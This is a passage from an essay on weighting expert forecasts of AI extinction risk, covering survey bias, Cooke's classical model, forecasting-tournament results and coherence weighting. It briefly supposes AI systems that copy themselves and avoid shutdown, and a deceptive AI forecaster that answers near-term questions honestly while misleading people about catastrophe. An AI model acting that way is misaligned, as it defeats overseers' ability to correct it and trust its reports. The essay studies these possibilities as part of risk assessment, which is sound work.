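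Bad criticism of a case is some evidence that the case is good, but the filter makes this evidence weaker than it seems. In the example, 94% of unconvinced people would be unable to answer the whole case because they had never heard it, whether or not the case was right. To learn much from critics' failures, an aggregator would need to look at critics who know the later arguments. The reader later found some of these critics and thought they engaged with most of the real points. They didn't persuade the reader that AI was safe, but some suggested other ways of looking at the problem that might change what to do about it.

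### Complaints from both sides

Forecasting projects have brought skeptics and concerned people together long enough to find out what each thinks the other has missed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

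Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many of the participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI extinction before. He quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the people he dealt with. Many superforecasters, he said, thought that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One participant didn't understand how an AI could grasp cause and effect until McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

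Another participant made the opposite complaint. In this person's experience, mostly the concerned camp understood machine learning only superficially, and its members had not dealt with the more substantial criticisms of their case. Both accounts could be right. If so, they give an aggregator no reason to favor either camp, because weights have to add up to 1 and halving everyone's weight for shallow knowledge does not change the aggregate.

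Some readers denied that there was much to know about the case for concern. One objected that a ten-year-old could follow the standard story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and that the superforecasters had surely heard such stories and found them implausible. Calling skeptics uninformed therefore assumes that the case has some depth. Whether people accept that assumption will tend to depend on whether they studied the case and were convinced or dropped it early.

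Alexander shows how easily a fair complaint can become circular. He put the chance of AI extinction at 33% before the tournament, then lowered it to between 20% and 25% after seeing the forecasters' low estimates. His strongest reason for not lowering it further was McCluskey's account, because the skeptics' objections sounded to him like "the same dumb arguments" he had dismissed elsewhere. That account was a secondhand report of a few skeptics' views from someone who rejected them. However, events have supported McCluskey on the hype question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most.

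The institute's follow-up project in 2023 was partly a response to such complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the eleven skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on how AI could transform the world, along with other material on existential risk. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and the foundation Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's case fairly well, and the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

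Ignorance of the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for these skeptics' estimates. It may still explain other people's, because the organizers picked these eleven for giving low estimates with well-written reasons, and nine of them were superforecasters. To prepare, the skeptics got a reading list from the other side, but the concerned group got no equivalent. That difference makes sense only if skeptics are more likely to have missed something.

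Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group and three were dissatisfied, while seven skeptics were satisfied and one was not. Some people still thought that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. One skeptic wrote that the concerned team spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The same skeptic, forecasting the price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". An admission like this is more useful to an aggregator than a complaint about the other side, because it is evidence of ignorance from someone with no motive to invent it, and it doesn't depend on how worried the person is about AI.

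### Recruitment and social pressure among the concerned

The concerned group's 20% median partly reflects how Rosenberg and colleagues found its members. They began with people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and supports work on AI safety, and then searched more widely for safety researchers and well-informed generalists. They sought people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and they required the skeptics to have put the chance of extinction below 1%. This was reasonable in a study of disagreement, but it means that neither median is an estimate of what experts in general think.

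People who volunteer to talk about AI risk can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, although the audience was a different kind of group, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that experts who volunteer for such surveys may also be more worried than their colleagues. It asked people about risks only in their own areas, where they may be especially worried.

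The opposite problem is that people who think the subject is silly won't bother to answer. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey of opinion in the field, by urging prominent researchers to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

The 2023 survey has faced the same suspicion, since only 15% of about 20,000 researchers replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace (2025), who leads the survey, argues that worried volunteers did not produce the 5% median:

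- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that it would ask about extinction.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in disgust.
- Only 10% had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and people who had thought little about them gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

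This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the result, but it is less conclusive about skeptics who never opened the survey. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people might be about 10% of those who didn't reply. Suppose the poll was right and all of them, about 1,700 people, would have put the risk at zero. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers collected. By Grace's figures that is still 5%, at least for one of the survey's questions on extinction.

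She also denies that the survey team had much to gain by pleasing its funders. Money for such work was easy to find. The team spent around $100,000 of it paying respondents, to get answers from people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation.

Social pressure is harder to measure, but *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) gives a first-hand account of it. Sempere, a forecaster, put the risk at about 10% by 2070 and considered it important, but he thought something had gone wrong when people around him treated catastrophe as almost certain. He worried mainly about a selection effect on the arguments. A small, clever community had spent years developing reasons for concern, and no comparable group had worked as hard on the other side. People who initially thought the idea was nonsense had usually moved on to other things,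 so nobody had developed the best skeptical arguments.

Sempere also felt that his friends expected him to accept certain claims, such as that breaking the risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities gives estimates that are too low. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, tended to become more worried. Separating people from their usual surroundings can make them more receptive to unusual ideas of every kind, so he did not count their change of mind as evidence that the worry was justified.

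Critics of Sempere's post answered that plenty of people had looked for arguments against AI risk, if not very deeply, and that after many years the thousandth new argument is less likely to change the overall assessment than the tenth. They also argued that, outside a few circles, someone who says machines may kill everyone risks sounding like a science-fiction fan, which presumably keeps some people's estimates down. Sempere himself warns against making too much of selection effects. Evolution is true, even though its defenders have also built up rebuttals that most creationists have never heard.

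### Employers, money and professional identity among skeptics

There is less direct evidence about what might bias skeptics. People who build AI for a living may not want to believe that it is dangerous. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were the most inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 out of 5, but academics were close behind at 3.27, and the industry figure seems to come from only 14 people. In the much larger *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%. If working for a company lowers people's estimates, the effect was too small to appear there, but such a broad comparison could easily miss an effect confined to a few leading companies or to people with large shareholdings.

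Financial interest is an awkward basis for accusing someone of bias, because it can explain either a high or a low estimate of the risk. A company that sells AI has a reason to call it safe, but it also has a reason to make its products sound powerful, and talk of extinction does that. An aggregator who would cite the same salary to dismiss either estimate has evidence that the person might be biased, but not that the bias lowered the estimate.

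Professional identity may matter more than money. Someone who has spent thirty years on neural networks might find it painful to conclude that the work endangers everyone. In Field's survey, 36% of industry respondents and 23% of academics wanted the most capable systems as fast as possible, and respondents' views on how soon to build them were closely related to how seriously they took the risk. But a researcher who believes that AI is safe has good reason to want it soon, so the relationship may not come from wishful thinking. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed about neural networks despite having spent their careers on them.

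Superforecasters have a different incentive, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Alexander considered whether this had lowered their estimates and mostly rejected the idea. The tournament's organizers had offered most of the money for other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of intermediate events. Participants also knew that if humanity survived, forecasts of 0.4% and 3% would score about the same, so they had little to gain by adjusting their answers in either direction.

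### Finding bias and inferring it

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it debunking when we reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), he asks how often this can justify keeping a belief that other people dispute. Debunking is tempting because it lets us explain the disagreement without answering anyone's arguments. But we may be biased too, and psychologists have found that people notice bias in others far more readily than in themselves, partly because they look inward for signs of it and find none. An aggregator who discounts the other camp for bias therefore needs some reason besides introspection to believe that their own camp is less biased.

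An aggregator can test a charge of bias or ignorance by asking whether they would have made it if the person had given the opposite estimate. An objection to how the concerned group was recruited passes this test. The organizers describe looking for people with high estimates, and a skeptic and a concerned observer should agree that they did. Objections to an expert's funding, or to a change of opinion that closely followed a change of job, also pass. Such evidence satisfies Independence because it doesn't rely on anybody's reasoning about the risk.

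Many published accusations do worse. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes bold claims by AI researchers partly to "opportunistic temptations to exploit the economic and sociopolitical turmoil around AI". Temptation exists, but it doesn't tell us who gave in to it. To pick out the opportunists by the boldness of their claims, we would have to know already that the claims were unjustified. (Grba also blames fuzzy theoretical assumptions, which is an argument about the subject and needs no theory of anyone's motives.)

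Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, approaches skeptics in much the same way. He classifies the varieties of skepticism, compares them with other kinds of scientific skepticism, analyzes their root causes and suggests ways of reducing them among AI researchers. Looking for the causes of skepticism in order to reduce it makes sense if the skeptics are wrong, as Yampolskiy believes. According to Field, he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Learning that skepticism has causes doesn't help an aggregator who hasn't decided who is right, because concern has causes too.

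The two sides failed to persuade each other, which could reflect bias on both sides. Karger and colleagues find this failure puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were ordinary people looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. This explanation doesn't depend on who is right, so it gives no reason to shift weight from one side to the other.

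### Why proof of bias does not give a corrected estimate

An aggregator with good independent evidence that social pressure raised someone's estimate to 20% still needs to know how much the pressure raised it. If the pressure multiplied the person's odds of catastrophe by 1.2, the estimate without it would have been about 17%. If it tripled the odds, the estimate would have been about 8%, and if it multiplied them by 50, about 0.5%. For the estimate to have been the skeptics' 0.12%, the pressure would have to have multiplied the odds by more than 200. A skeptic who attributes the whole gap to bias is therefore making a very strong claim about the size of the bias.

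The direction of response bias can also be unclear. In the 2023 survey, AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to reply, which would raise the median estimate of extinction risk. But people with first degrees from Asia, who gave higher estimates, were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, which would lower it. Grace accepts that both biases are probably real. Correcting for only one could make the survey less accurate.

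Some experts have already corrected their own estimates for bias. One person who replied to Sempere found the arguments for high risk fairly persuasive, but lowered their estimate to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. If an aggregator then cuts that person's odds to a third because they live among worried people, the estimate falls to 1.7%, and the aggregator has corrected for the same bias twice. A scientist at an AI company who is anxious not to seem bought might similarly overstate the danger.

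Discrediting one camp also doesn't support the other. If we learned that a group would have called the risk high whatever the evidence, its opinion would be no evidence about the risk, and we should return to what we would have thought without it. An aggregator who starts with the two medians, 20% and 0.12%, and excludes the concerned group for bias is left with 0.12% simply because only the skeptics remain, so the low figure still needs its own support. If the skeptics turn out to be biased too, the aggregator has no estimates left to average.

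Correcting properly for bias requires a baseline. Among the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, those funded by nonprofits were unfavorable far more often than those funded by drug companies. The nonprofit studies provide a rough baseline, so a reader can estimate how much the companies' money mattered. Nobody has such a baseline for AI catastrophe, because there is no group of experts whom both sides accept as unbiased.

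The closest thing to one may be the researchers in the 2023 survey who had hardly thought about the subject, whose median estimate was 5%. A skeptic can treat them as the baseline and attribute the 9% median among those who had thought more to self-selection. A concerned aggregator can treat the 5% as a first impression and the 9% as what people conclude after doing the reading. To find out who is right, researchers could pay a random sample of AI scientists to spend several weeks studying the best arguments on both sides. Because chance would decide who did the reading, as it did with Field's five-minute passages, any lasting change in their estimates would be an effect of study.

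## Choosing experts by their forecasting record

An aggregator can ask every expert the same questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do better. The aggregator then doesn't have to decide how much the experts' experiments, reading or motives should count. This method looks neutral in justification because the scoring doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of AI catastrophe. It could also be neutral in acceptance, because skeptics and concerned people can agree to the questions and the formula before they know who will do well.

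Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method of this kind, the classical model. It aims for what he calls rational consensus, in which experts and organizers commit to a way of combining opinions before they see the result. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that Cooke thinks a rational person could accept the principles behind the method, such as fairness and control by evidence. Anyone who accepts them and still rejects the method has to name a further principle that it violates. So a skeptic who had agreed to the test could not dismiss the resulting panel just because most of its members turned out to be worried.

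Regulators and scientists have used the classical model for dangers they could not simply wait to observe. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, the melting of ice sheets, and the eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995.

### How the classical model sets the weights

The analyst first writes seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane prefer questions on the subject itself whose answers will be published shortly after the study. They give the example of a hypothetical study in November 2019 that asks how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. Its seed questions could ask for the percentages from 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization would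 publish that December. Questions about the past or about a neighboring subject are less good, and questions about a neighboring subject's past are a last resort. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies.

Experts answer each question with three numbers. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) Each expert gave a median, a 5th percentile, which they thought the true number had only a 5% chance of falling below, and a 95th percentile, which they thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

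These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. To measure how far an expert departs from this, the analyst computes

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where M is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that actually fell into each interval, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares. D is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, so it runs from 0 to 1.

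An expert could earn a high calibration score with ranges so wide that they tell nobody anything. The model therefore also computes an information score, which rewards experts for narrowing things down:

I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the whole plausible range that the four intervals take up. On a question about a percentage, answering 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The model averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. It gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and divides the remaining products by their total to get the weights. For three invented experts with ten seed questions each, the results might look like this:

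| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but the truth falls outside them six times out of ten. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, so calibration usually determines who gets any weight. Information scores mostly separate experts who are about equally well calibrated. The analyst can try several calibration cutoffs and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions, which sometimes gives one expert all the weight.

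Cooke designed the model for quantities, but human extinction from AI is a yes-or-no event. Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used the model for such events, and that scoring experts reliably on them would take many more seed questions. They also want the seed questions to have the same format as the real question, since skill at one task may not carry over to another. Two studies found that experts who did well at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

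### How well performance weights have worked

Experts differ a good deal in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies, in which about three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. They set performance-based weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, measured by the product of calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance-based weights winning in at least 42 studies would be less than one in five million.

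The improvement is smaller for someone who only wants a best guess. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 65% larger than performance-weighted forecasts did, and 46% larger than forecasts that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. This implies that equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges, which doesn't require ranking them.

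Earlier tests gave mixed results. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several that removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. In one, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another covered 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his model. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. Removing one tail makes the first expert look better, so performance weights based on the remaining tosses would be 80% for the first expert and 20% for the second. The combined forecast for the removed toss is then 68% heads, although it landed tails. A later test that split the questions in many ways favored performance weights in 45 of 62 studies. Cooke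 has a stake in the method, but he published the data, and the critics used them to reach their less favorable results. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about the merits of performance weights.

Luck on the seed questions does not seem to explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven could each receive all of the weight or none, depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions the analysts used.

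All of these tests used some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. Cooke and colleagues accept that the results might not extend to the questions a study is meant to answer, if the differences between experts came from something peculiar to the seed questions. Colson and Cooke write in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that checking this directly is "rarely possible", because the answers seldom arrive in time.

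An expert's score also depends heavily on which seeds the analyst picks. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, recorded where the truth fell within each expert's range on every question in the ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions, almost all the experts erred in the same direction. An expert who tends to guess high will therefore score well if most of the seeds have surprisingly high answers, and badly if most have surprisingly low ones.

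### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts. The superforecasters had earned that name in earlier tournaments by giving very accurate answers for a year or two to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The domain experts published research on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, or had a strong record of working on such topics in industry.

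In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview the institute's research director about how it recruited these people. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts may also have stayed out, because they had more important things to do with the 50 hours the forecasting took.

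Participants first gave private estimates, then discussed them with people of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams thought. By the end, their median estimates for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
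| A natural event such as an asteroid causes human extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

"Extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The last row shows that the domain experts did not inflate every small probability, since the two groups agreed where the historical record gives a rough frequency. Their estimates for AI extinction started at 0.5% and 6%, and the gap then halved in percentage points, but Karger is not confident that persuasion was the cause. News at the time may have reassured the experts that people were paying attention to AI safety.

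Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts. Both forecasts could be too high or both too low, but any weighted average of 0.38% and 3% falls between them.

### The first resolved questions

The tournament also included many questions about the near future, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the typical participant.

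Combining forecasts helped far more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. If weight depended strictly on records, the no-change rule would get at least as much weight as a superforecaster, and it gives human extinction a probability of zero. That isn't evidence that humanity is safe, because the rule would give the same forecast whatever the danger. Before giving weight to a forecast on a new question, the aggregator therefore needs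 a reason to think that whatever produced the good score will work there too.

The two groups differed more on AI. Four questions concerned AI milestones that arrived sooner than participants expected, and the institute reports the probability that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
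| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were more accurate than the domain experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

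### How the choice of questions brings a view of the risk back in

An aggregator using these results has to decide which of them are relevant to AI extinction. The table below shows how that decision affects an estimate pooled from the medians of 0.38% and 3%. The weights are illustrative, and neither the institute nor Cooke proposes them.

| Basis for the weights | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Pooled risk |
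|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved questions, treated as a tie | 50% | 50% | 1.7% |
| AI milestones, in proportion to 9.7 and 24.6 | 28% | 72% | 2.3% |
| AI milestones, as four independent tests | 1.5% | 98.5% | 3.0% |
| Climate technology, in inverse proportion to the errors | 61% | 39% | 1.4% |

The third row uses Bayes' rule. An aggregator who began evenly split between the groups and treated the four milestones as unrelated would multiply each group's four probabilities together and end up favoring the domain experts by about 65 to 1. But the milestones were closely related, because language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four. If they amounted to a single surprise, the ratio would be nearer 24.6 to 9.7, as in the second row. The last row is the least reliable, because the tendency used there to judge AI specialists was observed in other specialists.

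The case for using the AI milestones is that they come from the right field, as seed questions should under Cooke's method. Many arguments for concern depend on how capable AI systems will become, so someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance has misjudged something that matters. Karger makes a related point in favor of the domain experts. Superforecasters proved themselves on ordinary geopolitical questions in fairly ordinary times, and if AI is changing the world very fast, perhaps only people who work at the frontier can keep up.

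Someone can be wrong about the speed of AI progress, though, without being far wrong about the danger. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a survey in which the organizers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even a superforecaster who became certain of rapid progress would still give a third of the domain experts' figure. The rest of the gap must come from questions on which benchmark scores provide little evidence, such as whether AI systems will turn against people and whether they could kill everyone.

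Questions about AI progress may also favor the concerned for a reason unrelated to judgment. A prediction that little will happen is proved wrong as soon as something does, but no one can disprove a prediction of catastrophe by 2100 until then. When progress is fast, people who always expect dramatic change will score well, and four related milestones are too few to distinguish them from people who understood what was coming.

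A skeptic would probably choose different seed questions, perhaps about whether governments act on warnings or whether a new technology causes the disaster its critics predict. Most such questions would end with nothing drastic happening, so skeptics would do well on them, as would the no-change rule. A concerned observer could object that these questions reward complacency. Each side would choose the questions that matter most in its own account of how a catastrophe would happen, or why it wouldn't.

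Both camps in the AI debate can therefore accept the scoring formula but still disagree about the list of questions. Cooke and colleagues recall that in the 2018 ice-sheet study, people spent more time agreeing on the best seed questions than writing them. Ice-sheet researchers presumably agree about far more than the two AI camps do.

### The search for questions that would move both sides

In the institute's 2023 follow-up with 22 people recruited for their opposed views, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for near-term questions that both camps would accept as relevant. They had the participants propose cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

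For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and how likely they would consider catastrophe after a yes and after a no. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

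It helps to work through an example to see why even a good crux is expected to achieve so little. Suppose that a concerned person at 20% thinks a yes has a probability of 40%, and would go to 26% after a yes and 16% after a no. A skeptic at 0.12% thinks a yes has a probability of 1%, and would go to 1% after a yes and 0.11% after a no. (Apart from the starting medians, only the skeptic's 1% figures resemble what the participants said.) Neither expects to move on average, since 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% is 20%, and the skeptic's figures likewise average 0.12%. But each expects the other to move:

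- If the skeptic is right about the probability of a yes, the concerned person will end up at 16.1% on average, which closes the gap by 3.9 points.
- If the concerned person is right about it, the skeptic will end up at about 0.47% on average, which closes the gap by less than 0.4 points.

A crux can be expected to close the gap only if the two sides expect different answers and the side that is wrong would change its mind a lot. The project found few such questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Many questions whose answers would have changed one side's views would have had little effect on the other's. Progress on most AI abilities and the economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, though people argue about them constantly.

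One reason may be that the camps disagree mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Questions that resolve by 2030 can hardly test a disagreement about the centuries after 2100. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%.

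The 5% figure makes the skeptics look more stubborn than they were. According to Karger, a yes on the METR question would have raised their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. This closes less than one percentage point of the gap, but the tenfold increase might matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk.

One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. This is reasonable, but an aggregator can't use the crux to score anyone, since each group's peers are the people whose reliability is in dispute.

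### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

The tournament results allow a direct check on whether accurate forecasters hold a particular view of AI risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

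This result shows that good short-term forecasters don't have a distinctive opinion about long-term questions, though they may still be better than others at answering them. Even if short-term skill carried over perfectly, an aggregator would have no clear reason to raise or lower the estimate, because the most accurate participants were about as divided as the least accurate. The result is also a weak test of any link between accuracy and opinion, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly and the participants' accuracy may have varied too little to reveal a modest correlation.

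People who disagree about what will happen by 2100 often make similar forecasts for the next year. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their suggestion that participants were looking for confirmation, which is easier when forecasts won't be checked soon. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right that the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Karger points out that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line near the start, and he calls it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

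There is also little evidence on whether anyone can forecast very unlikely events well. Suppose there were a hundred independent questions that each had about the same probability as AI extinction. If that probability was 3%, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 5%. If it was 0.38%, the chance of none happening would be 68%. The outcomes would therefore be strong evidence about which group's estimates were more accurate. But someone would have to show that the questions resembled AI extinction closely enough for success on them to count, and the two groups would disagree about that too.

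Some better evidence will arrive in 2030, when the next large set of tournament questions resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he hasn't, superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that experts did. The institute acknowledges that even a clear win for one group would leave open how much to trust that group's forecasts about 2100.

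### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as strong teams of people, so an aggregator who chooses experts only by their records would have to include them. In some ways they would be ideal for Cooke's method. Each system can answer thousands of seed questions, so the aggregator could measure its calibration far more precisely than a person's from 15 questions. The questions would have to be about the future, because a system's training data may include the answers to older ones. The aggregator would also have to avoid counting copies of the same system as separate experts, since copies would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

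Whether to trust such a system about AI catastrophe depends partly on what one already thinks of the risk. Some people are concerned because they expect advanced AI to mislead the humans who rely on it. They have a reason to doubt an AI system's reassurances, even if it has a perfect record on elections and gold prices, because a deceptive system could answer those questions honestly. A skeptic who finds this scenario absurd might instead doubt an alarming estimate. AI systems learn from human writing, and people who worry about AI have written much of what exists on how it could destroy us, so the system might only be repeating what they wrote.

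An aggregator could try to satisfy both sides by using AI forecasters for questions such as how quickly computing power will get cheaper, and people for the question of catastrophe. That may be sensible, but it means accepting that a good record on near-term questions does not by itself qualify a forecaster to judge the risk of catastrophe.

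## Measures of expertise that need no known outcome

An aggregator can sometimes learn about an expert's judgment without knowing the right answers. If someone says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and also that it probably won't, we can see the mistake today. Several existing scores compare a person's answers with each other or with other people's answers. If one of these scores identified good judges of AI risk, nobody would have to wait until 2100 or agree on a list of seed questions.

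### Coherence weighting

A person's probabilities often contradict each other. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled forecasters who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Coherence weighting gives less weight to people who make such mistakes.

Suppose an expert gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.3 and, fifty questions later, gives humanity a 0.9 probability of avoiding one. These add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. The aggregator first replaces them with the nearest pair that adds up to 1, by taking 0.1 off each to get 0.2 and 0.8. The aggregator then measures how far the answers had to move:

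ι = √[(0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.9 − 0.8)²] = 0.14

An expert whose answers already fit together has an ι of 0. One common formula makes each weight proportional to e^(−βι), where the aggregator chooses β to set how severely to punish incoherence. If the other member of the panel is a skeptic whose 0.12% and 99.88% fit perfectly, the choice of β matters a lot:

| β | Weight on the incoherent expert | Aggregate |
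|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 46% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.12% |

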